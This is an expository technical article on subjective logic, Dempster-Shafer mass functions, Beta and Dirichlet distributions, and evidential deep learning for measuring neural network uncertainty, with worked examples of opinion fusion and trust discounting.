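# Subjective logic and evidential deep learning for neural network uncertainty

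## Belief masses, Dirichlet distributions and the uncertainty of classifiers

Audun Jøsang introduced subjective logic in 1997 as a calculus for reasoning from incomplete evidence. Its basic object is the opinion, which gives the amount of support for each possible answer to a question and, as a separate number, the amount of support that is missing. Evidential deep learning applies this idea to neural networks. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) trained a network whose output for each image can be converted into an opinion. A low total of evidence can then indicate that an image is unlike anything in the training data.

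An ordinary classifier can assign a high probability to one class even when the input belongs to none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until it misread only 1.69% of the test digits. When they gave it printed letters instead, the probability of its top choice still averaged 92%. The average was 91% for random noise and only 86% for the test digits that the network misread.

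These probabilities come from the softmax function, the usual last step of a classifier. The network computes one score, or logit, z_k for each of K classes, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so any information in the scores' overall level is lost. For example, scores of (0, 0) and (9, 9) both give each class a probability of one half. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, identifies the lost information in the two-class case. He treats each input feature as evidence for one class or the other and adds up the weights of evidence, w⁺ for the first class and w⁻ for the second. The output probability of the first class is then 1 / (1 + exp(w⁻ − w⁺)). An input with no evidence for either class gets 0.5, and so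 does an input with strong but equal evidence for both. The sum w⁺ + w⁻ would distinguish the two inputs, but the output doesn't depend on it. The sum also can't be read directly from a trained network, because ordinary training leaves some of the parameters needed to calculate it undetermined.

Classifiers can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network becomes nearly certain of one class as almost any input is scaled up. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, which makes the whole network linear within each of a finite number of regions. As the scaling factor grows, the input eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes linearly with the factor. The logits have different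 slopes, so the gap between the steepest and the rest grows without limit and the top probability tends to 1. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays this. The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a ceiling. Still, when Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise, a median factor of 1.5 was enough to bring their digit network to 99.9% confidence.

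### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone who speaks no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail is as unsure as someone calling a coin toss, but could look the word up in a dictionary, whereas the result of the toss can't be known in advance. A probability of 0.5 describes both situations, so a single probability does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

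Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that a system forced to answer may have no use for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The distinction starts to matter once the system can decline, wait, or ask for more data.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Two classes that overlap heavily on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is available, so uncertainty that seemed irreducible can turn out to be reducible. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that in machine-learning practice, epistemic uncertainty usually has the narrower meaning of uncertainty about the model's parameters after training. Under this definition, it should fall as the training set grows, which can be tested.

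### Mass functions and Dempster's rule

One way to distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence is to give ignorance its own share of the probability. Arthur Dempster developed this method in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer reworked it in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, Dempster (2007) describes this as adding a third category, "don't know", to true and false. Every assertion then has three non-negative numbers that sum to one: the probability for it, the probability against it, and the probability of "don't know".

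Let Θ be a finite set of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. A mass function m assigns each subset A of Θ a number between 0 and 1, with zero for the empty set and a total of one across all subsets. The mass m(A) is the share of belief, based on the evidence, assigned to the answer being somewhere in A without favouring any smaller part of A.

Suppose that, for an image of a smudged digit, the mass function m assigns 0.5 to {7}, 0.3 to {1, 7} and 0.2 to Θ, the set of all ten digits. The 0.3 is evidence that the digit is a one or a seven, but does not distinguish between them. The 0.2 represents "I do not know", because Θ includes every digit. If all the mass is on single outcomes, m is an ordinary probability distribution, and if all of it is on Θ, m is vacuous and represents complete ignorance. Evidential networks output a simple kind of opinion, with mass only on single outcomes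 and on Θ. The mass on Θ is the uncertainty mass, u.

Two independent pieces of evidence about the same question combine by Dempster's rule, a name that Shafer gave it:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = [1 / (1 − κ)] × Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summing over all pairs B, C with B ∩ C = A

Here A is any non-empty subset, and κ, the degree of conflict, is the sum of the products m₁(B) m₂(C) over all pairs B and C that do not overlap. The rule multiplies every mass in the first source by every mass in the second and assigns each product to the intersection of the two sets. It then discards the products whose sets do not overlap and rescales the rest to sum to one.

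A small case shows the steps. Source one puts 0.6 on "cat" and 0.4 on the whole set {cat, dog}. Source two puts 0.5 on "dog" and 0.5 on the whole set. The four products are:

- cat with dog, 0.30, a contradiction
- cat with the whole set, 0.30, credited to cat
- the whole set with dog, 0.20, credited to dog
- the whole set with itself, 0.20, credited to the whole set

So κ is 0.3, and dividing the other products by 0.7 gives cat 0.43, dog 0.29 and "don't know" 0.29. Combining an opinion with a vacuous source leaves the opinion unchanged, as it should.

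Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent, and its rescaling removes all trace of their disagreement from the result. Dempster regards conflict as neither good nor bad in general. It may reflect combinations that are logically impossible, or it may be a sign that one of the inputs should be questioned. The analyst has to decide which applies, because the rule does not distinguish the two cases.

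### The Beta and Dirichlet distributions

The other way to represent ignorance separately is to use a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the probabilities themselves. For a coin with unknown chance p of heads, the standard choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1) for positive parameters α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), and Beta(1, 1) makes every value of p equally likely.

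Updating a Beta(α, β) distribution over a coin's probability p of landing heads only requires counting heads and tails. The probability of seeing h heads and t tails in a given order is p^h (1−p)^t. Multiplying the density by this expression adds h and t to the exponents, so the new distribution is Beta(α + h, β + t). For example, seven heads and three tails turn a flat Beta(1, 1) into Beta(8, 4), which has a mean of two thirds.

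The Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about the probabilities of K outcomes. It has one positive parameter α_k for each outcome, and its density over the probability vector (p₁, …, p_K) is proportional to the product of the terms p_k^(α_k−1). Each observation of outcome k adds one to α_k. The sum of the parameters, S, is called the Dirichlet strength. The probability p_k has mean μ_k = α_k / S and variance μ_k(1 − μ_k) / (S + 1), so for fixed means the distribution concentrates more tightly around its mean as S grows.

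The parameters of a flat Dirichlet distribution over three outcomes, (1, 1, 1), become (2, 2, 2) after each outcome is seen once and (20, 20, 20) after each is seen nineteen times.

| Parameters | S | Mean of each probability | Standard deviation of each | Mean of the first after one more observation of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.429 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 60 | 0.333 | 0.060 | 0.344 |

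A softmax output can represent only the mean, which is the same for both distributions. The larger parameters describe a three-sided die that is close to fair, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. With (2, 2, 2), the die may be fair or badly loaded, and one more roll moves the estimate about nine times as far as it would with the larger parameters.

Jøsang's opinions connect mass functions with Dirichlet distributions. For a given base rate (the probability of each outcome before any evidence), an opinion corresponds to exactly one Beta or Dirichlet distribution, and the opinion's uncertainty mass shrinks as S grows. For a tally of dice rolls, S follows directly from the counts. A neural network is usually trained with only one label per image, so there are no repeated outcomes to count, and the training procedure has to shape the S that the network outputs. The main dispute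 about evidential networks is whether an S obtained this way measures lack of knowledge.

### How researchers measure uncertainty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q. It is the average, under P, of log(P/Q), and it is zero only when the two agree. It is not symmetric, so the direction in which a training method uses it can matter. If P is a 90/10 coin and Q is a fair one, the divergence is 0.37 (in natural logarithms), but it is 0.51 when the two are swapped. Sensoy and colleagues, for example, penalise misleading evidence by its KL divergence from a flat Dirichlet distribution.

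Three tasks recur in the experiments. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data, such as letters given to a network trained on digits. Misclassification detection means assigning higher uncertainty to wrong predictions than to correct ones on familiar inputs. Abstention means declining to predict when uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and passing the case to a person or another system. Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. For example, a blurred seven may warrant abstention even though it comes from the training distribution.

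The usual metric for both detection tasks is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector correctly ranks two randomly chosen examples, one from each of the two groups it must tell apart. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

Softmax confidence looks much better by this measure than the 92% figure suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel ranked digits and letters by top probability alone and got an AUROC of 85%. The AUROC was 97% for detecting misclassified digits and 87% for detecting errors on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes. AUROC depends only on order, so it can be high even when letters average 92% confidence, as long as most digits score higher. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline as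 nontrivial to beat, and evidential uncertainty has to beat it to be an improvement.

A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly in practice. Hein and colleagues tested their own digit network on handwritten letters. Its mean confidence was 0.82 on letters and 0.99 on digits, and the AUROC was 88%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of digits, the network also accepted 37% of letters.

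### Dropout and deep ensembles

Most evidential papers compare their results with those of two older methods. Both methods produce several predictions for the same input and measure how much those predictions disagree. If every prediction is 50/50, the classes are evenly balanced for that input. If half the predictions strongly favour one class and half the other, the average is still 50/50, but the uncertainty is about the model itself.

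Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on at prediction time and run the same input T times with different units off. They use the average output as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. They show that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all plausible settings of the weights. When they gradually rotated an image of the digit 1, the network began to classify it as a 5, but its outputs varied widely over 100 passes, which made the error detectable.

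The method needs no retraining if the network already used dropout. It requires T forward passes for every prediction, which can run in parallel but still add computation. Gal and Ghahramani found that 10 passes can give a reasonable estimate. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 and found no significant change with 50 or 500.

A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks, each trained on the full data from a different random start. This requires five times as much training and parameter storage as a single network, and five forward passes per prediction, but it also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five.

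Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested digit classifiers on letters. As they added networks, the ensemble's predictions on letters spread over the ten digits much faster than dropout's did with the same number of passes. Dropout still gave some letters near-certain labels. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. When they mixed digits and letters and kept only high-confidence predictions, as an abstaining system would, dropout's accuracy stayed low even at strict thresholds, while the ensemble was far more accurate.

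The advantage is smaller elsewhere. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published AUROCs for OOD detection. In one comparison, with photographs of objects as the familiar inputs and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, plain softmax reached 90.6% and an ensemble 93.3%. In another, which pooled many datasets, softmax scored 72.6%, dropout 73.5% and an ensemble 72.8%. Gains of that size may not justify five times the computation, particularly in a car or a clinic that needs an answer quickly. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, present this extra computation as the main reason to want evidential networks, which produce a Dirichlet distribution from one network in one forward pass.

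## Jøsang's opinions and their link to Beta and Dirichlet distributions (1997–2005)

Jøsang set out the full definitions of subjective logic in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), four years after its first version. He objected that standard logic treats every proposition as true or false, although nobody can establish a fact about the world with absolute certainty, and that it does not represent who is making the judgement. Several calculi already allowed for ignorance, but in Jøsang's view this solved only the first problem, because a belief always belongs to someone. He therefore gave each opinion an owner, and wrote ω_x^A for agent A's opinion about proposition x.

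Subjective logic differs from fuzzy logic in that its propositions have definite meanings. Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, illustrates the difference with "tall" and "enemy aircraft". We may know a person's height exactly and still hesitate to call them tall, because the category has no sharp boundary. An aircraft either is an enemy or isn't, but we may have little evidence about which.

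Adding a third truth value for "don't know" would not have been enough. In *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2013) makes this point about Kleene's three-valued logic, which has true, false and undefined. If the result of each coin toss is undefined, then so is the claim that the next thousand tosses will all be heads, although that claim is almost certainly false. A person with no evidence about a particular case may still know roughly how common such cases are, and the calculus must be able to represent that knowledge.

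### The binomial opinion

A binomial opinion is about a proposition x with two possible answers. It consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, written (b, d, u, a):

- b, belief, is the mass supporting x
- d, disbelief, is the mass supporting the negation of x
- u, the uncertainty mass, is the mass committed to neither
- a, the base rate, is the probability of x in the absence of evidence

The three masses satisfy b + d + u = 1. The projected probability, the single probability that the opinion implies, is

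P(x) = b + a·u

For example, the opinion (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5) has a projected probability of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The base rate determines how much of the uncertainty mass u counts towards x, so its effect grows with u and is zero when u is zero.

Since the masses sum to one, Jøsang draws each opinion as a point in an equilateral triangle. The top corner is complete uncertainty, the bottom corners are complete belief and complete disbelief, and the height of the point is the uncertainty u. The bottom edge is an ordinary probability scale from 0 to 1, with the base rate a marked on it. A line through the opinion, parallel to the line from the top corner to the base rate, meets the bottom edge at the projected probability P(x). Moving down this line converts uncertainty into belief and disbelief in the proportions a and 1 − a.

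An opinion at the top corner, with u = 1, is vacuous, and its projected probability is the base rate. An opinion on the bottom edge, with u = 0, is dogmatic and is equivalent to an ordinary probability. An opinion at either bottom corner is absolute and is equivalent to TRUE or FALSE in binary logic. Jøsang chose the word "dogmatic" because he regards zero uncertainty about a real situation as an extreme position that only an infinite amount of evidence could justify.

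### From a mass function to an opinion

In the 2001 paper, an opinion about a set x of possible states summarizes one of Shafer's mass functions. Belief in x is the total mass on sets entirely inside x, disbelief is the total mass on sets entirely outside x, and uncertainty is the total mass on sets partly inside x and partly outside it.

Jøsang works through a case with four states, x₁ to x₄, and asks for the opinion that the true state is x₂ or x₃.

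| Set | Mass | Contributes to | Share of the set's states that are x₂ or x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.10 | disbelief | 0 |
| {x₂} | 0.20 | belief | 1 |
| {x₃} | 0.20 | belief | 1 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 0.10 | uncertainty | 1/2 |
| {x₂, x₃, x₄} | 0.30 | uncertainty | 2/3 |
| all four | 0.10 | uncertainty | 1/2 |

The masses add up to b = 0.4, d = 0.1 and u = 0.5. Jøsang calls the share in the last column the relative atomicity. To get a probability, he splits the mass on each set equally among its states, which is the same as multiplying each mass by its relative atomicity. The products sum to 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70. He then chooses a so that b + a·u equals this probability, which gives a = (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.60.

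This 0.60 is an average of the shares for the three overlapping sets, weighted by the sets' masses, so it depends on the evidence. The prior probability of x₂ or x₃ would be 0.5, because they are two of the four states.

In *Probabilistic Logic under Uncertainty* (2007), Jøsang removed this dependence. He allowed mass only on single states and on the whole set, and defined the base rate as the probability of each state before any evidence. The number of states now determines only the default base rate, which is 1/k for each of k states.

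Counting states is a poor general rule for setting base rates. Suppose a doctor has no evidence about whether a patient has a particular infection, so the opinion is vacuous. Counting the two states, infected and not infected, would give a probability of one half. Jøsang would instead take the base rate from population statistics. With an illustrative base rate of 1%, the vacuous opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.01) projects to 1%. A very uncertain opinion about a rare disease therefore can't favour the diagnosis. If u is 0.9, the projected probability is at most 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 11%.

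Such statistics may not exist for events that happen only once. The base rate is then a judgement, and two people may reasonably choose different values.

### The Ellsberg urn

Jøsang used a puzzle from the economist Daniel Ellsberg to show what a separate uncertainty mass can add. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You first choose between winning $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red (option I) and winning $100 if it is black (option II). You then choose between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow (option III) and winning $100 if it is black or yellow (option IV).

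Most people choose I and IV. If they are maximising expected winnings, these choices contradict each other, because preferring I to II implies that red is more probable than black, while preferring IV to III implies the opposite, since yellow wins in both III and IV.

The description of the urn puts a mass of 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. Jøsang derives four opinions from it:

| Option | Wins on | Opinion (b, d, u, a) | Projected probability |
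|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | (1/3, 2/3, 0, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| II | black | (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1/2) | 1/3 |
| III | red or yellow | (1/3, 0, 2/3, 1/2) | 2/3 |
| IV | black or yellow | (2/3, 1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 |

The projected probabilities are equal within each pair, but options I and IV have no uncertainty mass. Jøsang ranks opinions by projected probability and breaks ties by putting the less uncertain one first. The popular choices are consistent under that ordering.

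The opinions represent the difference between a known and an unknown mixture, but the example explains people's choices less well. Jøsang supports his tie-breaking rule by citing Ellsberg's findings, so the rule's agreement with them is not an independent test. The rule also uses uncertainty only to break exact ties. With 29 red balls and 61 black or yellow ones, it would favour black over red even if a person strongly disliked betting on an unknown mixture. Jøsang acknowledges that other models of uncertain probability can also explain the paradox.

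### Translation into a Beta distribution

An opinion can also come from counting. Suppose an observer has seen x happen r times and fail to happen s times. Jøsang represents this evidence by a Beta distribution with parameters

α = r + W·a and β = s + W·(1 − a)

The prior weight W is the number of pseudo-observations that the base rate is worth. In 2001 Jøsang fixed it at 2, so that with a base rate of one half and no observations the distribution is the flat Beta(1, 1). The corresponding opinion is

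b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

and, as long as u is not zero, the inverse is

r = W·b / u, s = W·d / u

The denominator r + s + W equals α + β, which corresponds to the Dirichlet strength S, so u = W / S. With W = 2, the uncertainty mass is 1 before any observations, 0.5 after two, 0.2 after eight and 0.02 after 98. It depends only on the number of observations, not on how they divide between x and its negation.

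In his 2016 tutorial, Jøsang uses the opinion (0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9). The inverse formulas give r = 2 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 2 and s = 2 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 1, so the opinion is equivalent to two observations for x and one against. The base rate adds 1.8 pseudo-observations for x and 0.2 against, which makes the distribution Beta(3.8, 1.2). Its mean is 3.8 / 5 = 0.76, the same as the projected probability, 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4. The observations alone would give 0.67. With ten times as many observations in the same proportion, the mean falls to 0.68, because the base rate still adds only two pseudo-observations in total.

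Jøsang justifies the translation by requiring the opinion and the Beta distribution to have the same mean. He also requires b to grow with r, d to grow with s, and u to shrink as evidence accumulates. Other formulas also satisfy these conditions, but only Jøsang's remain if b, d and u must also be independent of the base rate. His later papers keep the 2001 version for two outcomes, although critics later objected that the translation had changed over the years.

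The translation is exact for counts, but it can lose information when the opinion comes from another source. For example, the opinion about black in the Ellsberg urn, (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1/2), translates into r = 0 and s = 1, which gives Beta(1, 2). This distribution assigns a probability of 1/9 to more than two thirds of the balls being black, which is impossible because 30 of the 90 balls are red. Jøsang would probably not be troubled by this, because he holds that belief functions can only estimate the probabilities of real events, not set bounds on them. Still, the example shows that an opinion's u may not correspond to any actual number of observations, even when the formula gives one.

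### More than two outcomes

A multinomial opinion has a belief mass b_i and a base rate a_i for each of k outcomes, and a single uncertainty mass u. The belief masses and u sum to one, as do the base rates. If outcome i has occurred r_i times and R is the total number of observations, then

b_i = r_i / (R + W), u = W / (R + W), P_i = b_i + a_i·u

The equivalent Dirichlet distribution has parameters α_i = r_i + W·a_i. Going the other way, r_i = W·b_i / u.

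Jøsang illustrates these formulas with an urn containing red, yellow and black balls in unknown proportions. An observer draws eight balls, replacing each one, and gets six red, one yellow and one black. With W = 2 and base rates of 1/3, the belief masses are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and u is 0.2. The projected probability of red is 0.6 + 0.2 / 3, or two thirds. It stays at two thirds if the observer merges yellow and black into "not red", as long as red keeps its base rate of 1/3.

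The choice of W matters more as the number of outcomes grows. A flat Dirichlet distribution over k outcomes needs every parameter to be 1, so W must equal k. Sensoy and colleagues made this choice in the first evidential network. Jøsang normally keeps W = 2. In his example, one of 100 possible outcomes has occurred in all 100 observations so far. With W = 100, its projected probability is only 101/200, or about one half. With W = 2, it is 98%, which is closer to what most people would conclude.

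Keeping W at 2 also has a drawback. Each of the 100 outcomes then starts with a parameter of only 0.02, so the distribution is far from flat and is concentrated on probability vectors in which one or a few outcomes have nearly all the probability. As a result, a single observation raises the projected probability of the observed outcome from 1% to 34%. With W = 100, it would rise only to about 2%.

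Other work also supports a light prior. In *Inference with Multinomial Data* (2011), De Campos and Benavoli compared estimators by mean-squared error and found that raw frequencies become preferable to the usual Bayesian estimates as the number of categories increases. *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* (2022), co-authored by Jøsang, proposes a compromise in which W starts at k, making the distribution flat before any evidence, and then falls as evidence arrives, so that the prior does not outweigh the observations when there are many outcomes.

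### Vague and conflicting evidence

Unlike multinomial opinions, hyper-opinions can represent evidence that narrows the answer to a few outcomes but not to one. They allow belief mass on any set of outcomes except the empty set and the full set. Jøsang gives the example of a sensor that checks 100 eggs for three possible mutations. It identifies the third mutation in 20 eggs and narrows the mutation in the other 80 to the first or second. With W = 2, the hyper-opinion has a belief mass of 0.20 on the third mutation and 0.78 on the set containing the first two, leaving 0.02 as uncertainty. More readings of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty but would never distinguish the first mutation from the second.

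A hyper-opinion over k outcomes can have up to 2^k − 2 belief masses, which is 6 for three outcomes and 1,022 for ten. The matching distribution over the original outcomes is not, in general, a Dirichlet distribution.

Jøsang, Cho and Chen, in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (2018), give names to several ways in which an opinion can be inconclusive. Vacuity is a lack of evidence, and its measure is the uncertainty mass u. Vagueness is the mass on sets of several outcomes, as with the 80 ambiguous eggs. Dissonance is conflict between masses that support different outcomes. For a multinomial opinion, they define it as

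Diss = Σ_i b_i × [Σ_{j≠i} b_j·Bal(j, i)] / [Σ_{j≠i} b_j]

where Bal(j, i) = 1 − |b_j − b_i| / (b_j + b_i). The balance Bal is 1 when two masses are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. Each belief mass therefore adds to the dissonance to the extent that masses of similar size oppose it. With only two outcomes, the formula reduces to twice the smaller of b and d. The following values are for W = 2 and a base rate of one half:

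| Observations for and against | b | d | Vacuity (u) | Dissonance | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 49 and 49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 98 and 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.99 |

Someone with no observations should look for evidence, but someone with 49 observations for and 49 against would gain little from more of the same. Low uncertainty u therefore doesn't guarantee that an opinion supports a decision.

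High dissonance can have several causes, and the measure does not distinguish between them. Jøsang and colleagues list faulty sensors, deliberate deception and a situation that changes between observations. A fair coin would also produce high dissonance. They also use "aleatory" differently from how machine-learning researchers usually use "aleatoric". They call doubt about whether a die is loaded aleatory because it concerns long-run frequencies. Machine-learning researchers would normally call that doubt epistemic, because more throws would settle the question.

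## Fusing, discounting and reasoning with opinions (2001–2018)

Most practical problems involve several questions or several sources, so subjective logic has operators that compute new opinions from existing ones. For the logical operators, the projected probability of the result follows from ordinary probability theory, but deciding how much uncertainty the result should have is harder.

### Conjunction

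Suppose a process works only if both of its parts work. An engineer with an opinion about each part needs an opinion about the conjunction, "x and y". For independent propositions, Jøsang defined it as

b = b_x·b_y

d = d_x + d_y − d_x·d_y

u = b_x·u_y + u_x·b_y + u_x·u_y

a = [P(x)·P(y) − b] / u

Belief in the conjunction requires support for both propositions, and disbelief in either one adds to disbelief in the conjunction. The base rate formula makes the conjunction's projected probability equal to the product of the two propositions' projected probabilities.

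In Jøsang's example, the engineer holds the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5) about one part and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5) about the other. The opinion about the whole process is (0.08, 0.82, 0.10, 0.475), which projects to a probability of 0.1275, the product of the two parts' projected probabilities, 0.85 and 0.15.

Disjunction, "x or y", works the same way with belief and disbelief exchanged. Both operators require independent inputs, so an opinion must not enter a calculation twice. For example, "x and (y or z)" generally gives a different opinion from "(x and y) or (x and z)", although the two are logically equivalent. Only the first is correct, because the second treats the two appearances of x as independent.

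The formulas give the correct mean but not the correct spread. The product of two Beta-distributed probabilities is not, in general, Beta-distributed, so no opinion represents it exactly. Jøsang noticed the mismatch when he combined two vacuous opinions with base rates of one half, each of which corresponds to a uniform distribution. The exact density of the product is −ln(p), while the conjunction operator gives Beta(0.5, 1.5). Both have a mean of 0.25, but the standard deviation is 0.22 for the exact product and 0.25 for the operator's result. Jøsang suggested several possible causes without choosing between them. He concluded that the operator was at least a good approximation, because he took this to be the worst case.

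The error can be proportionally larger. Suppose each part has worked in all 18 of its trials, so that both opinions are (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.5). Their conjunction has an uncertainty mass of 0.19, which corresponds to about 8.5 observations. The operator's Beta distribution has a standard deviation of 0.087, compared with 0.064 for the exact product. A Beta distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation would correspond to about 18.5 observations, so the operator discards more than half of the evidence.

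Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables*, avoid this loss by matching the variance as well as the mean. If X and Y have means μ_X and μ_Y and variances σ_X² and σ_Y², the variance of their product is

σ_X²·μ_Y² + σ_Y²·μ_X² + σ_X²·σ_Y²

They choose the Beta distribution with this variance and the mean μ_X·μ_Y, then convert it back into an opinion. For Jøsang's two-part process, this would lower the uncertainty mass from 0.10 to about 0.085.

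Cerutti and colleagues tested the method on logic programs, which derive the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities of basic facts. They estimated the facts' probabilities from small simulated samples and compared the results with the true values over 1,000 runs. Their operators did better than the standard ones. With the standard operators, the uncertainty of the answer depends on the order of the calculation. Moment matching reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because the variance still changes when one multiplies out a bracket.

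### Cumulative and averaging fusion

Two agents may also have opinions about the same proposition. Suppose A has seen a machine succeed eight times and fail twice, and B has seen it succeed once and fail once. With W = 2, the belief, disbelief and uncertainty masses are (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) for A and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) for B.

If they watched the machine at different times, a single observer present throughout would have seen nine successes and three failures. The combined opinion is therefore (9/14, 3/14, 2/14), or (0.643, 0.214, 0.143). This is cumulative fusion, which Jøsang called consensus in 2001. An opinion with uncertainty mass u rests on W(1/u − 1) observations, and adding these totals for A and B gives

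1/u = 1/u_A + 1/u_B − 1

The belief mass follows from adding the successes:

b = (b_A·u_B + b_B·u_A) / (u_A + u_B − u_A·u_B)

Disbelief has the same form. This is the ordinary updating of a Beta distribution, written in terms of opinions.

If A and B watched during the same period, adding their counts would count some events twice. Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, recommends averaging the counts in this case. The averages are 4.5 successes and 1.5 failures, which give (0.563, 0.188, 0.250). The formulas for averaging fusion are

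b = (b_A·u_B + b_B·u_A) / (u_A + u_B), u = 2·u_A·u_B / (u_A + u_B)

Averaging an opinion with itself leaves it unchanged, whereas cumulative fusion doubles its evidence. But if one opinion is vacuous, meaning its source has no evidence, averaging halves the other source's evidence, whereas cumulative fusion leaves it unchanged. If two observation periods overlap only partly, neither rule is exactly right.

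Cumulative fusion adds evidence, so an analyst can undo it by subtraction, which Jøsang calls fission. If the fused opinion is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and B contributed (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), subtracting B's evidence leaves 29 observations for the proposition and one against, which gives the opinion (0.91, 0.03, 0.06). Jøsang's paper gives the belief as 0.93, but the masses would then sum to more than one.

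### Weighted, constraint and compromise fusion

Three other operators make different assumptions about the sources:

- Weighted fusion averages the evidence but gives each source a weight of 1 − u. A vacuous source therefore has no effect. It suits a group of specialists who are each certain only about cases in their own field.
- Constraint fusion applies Dempster's rule, which discards conflict, to the belief masses and averages the base rates, again with weights of 1 − u.
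- Compromise fusion keeps the belief that all sources share, then turns conflicting belief into belief in a set of outcomes. If two doctors favour different diagnoses, the result can strongly support "one of these two" without favouring either.

In *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018) applied the operators to three opinions, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), each with a base rate of 0.5.

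| Fusion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.651 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.721 |
| Averaging | 0.509 | 0.164 | 0.327 | 0.673 |
| Weighted | 0.562 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.708 |
| Constraint | 0.738 | 0.184 | 0.078 | 0.777 |
| Compromise | 0.629 | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.723 |

The projected probabilities are fairly close, but the highest uncertainty mass is more than four times the lowest. A system that abstains when u exceeds 0.2 would answer under three of these rules and abstain under the other two. The opinions alone don't determine which rule is right, because they contain no record of whether the sources shared evidence.

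Extending these operators to three sources required new definitions because some are not associative, so the result depends on how the sources are grouped. Suppose three sources have seen 12, 6 and 0 successes. The mean is 6, but averaging the first two and then averaging that result with the third gives 4.5. In 2017, Jøsang and two co-authors published formulas for cumulative and averaging fusion of many sources. Van der Heijden and colleagues added weighted and compromise fusion, as well as constraint fusion for sources with different base rates.

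The 2017 formulas divided by zero when at least two sources had no uncertainty and another had some. The corrected version keeps only the dogmatic opinions, those with u = 0, since zero uncertainty corresponds to infinite evidence. This follows from the definitions, but it lets a single source that wrongly reports u = 0 override any number of sources that report some uncertainty.

### Trust discounting

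Fusion takes every opinion at face value. When A has reason to doubt B, A can first weaken B's opinion by trust discounting. In the 2001 version, A has an opinion (b_T, d_T, u_T, a_T) about whether B is knowledgeable and truthful. If B's opinion about x is (b, d, u, a), A derives the opinion

(b_T·b, b_T·d, d_T + u_T + b_T·u, a)

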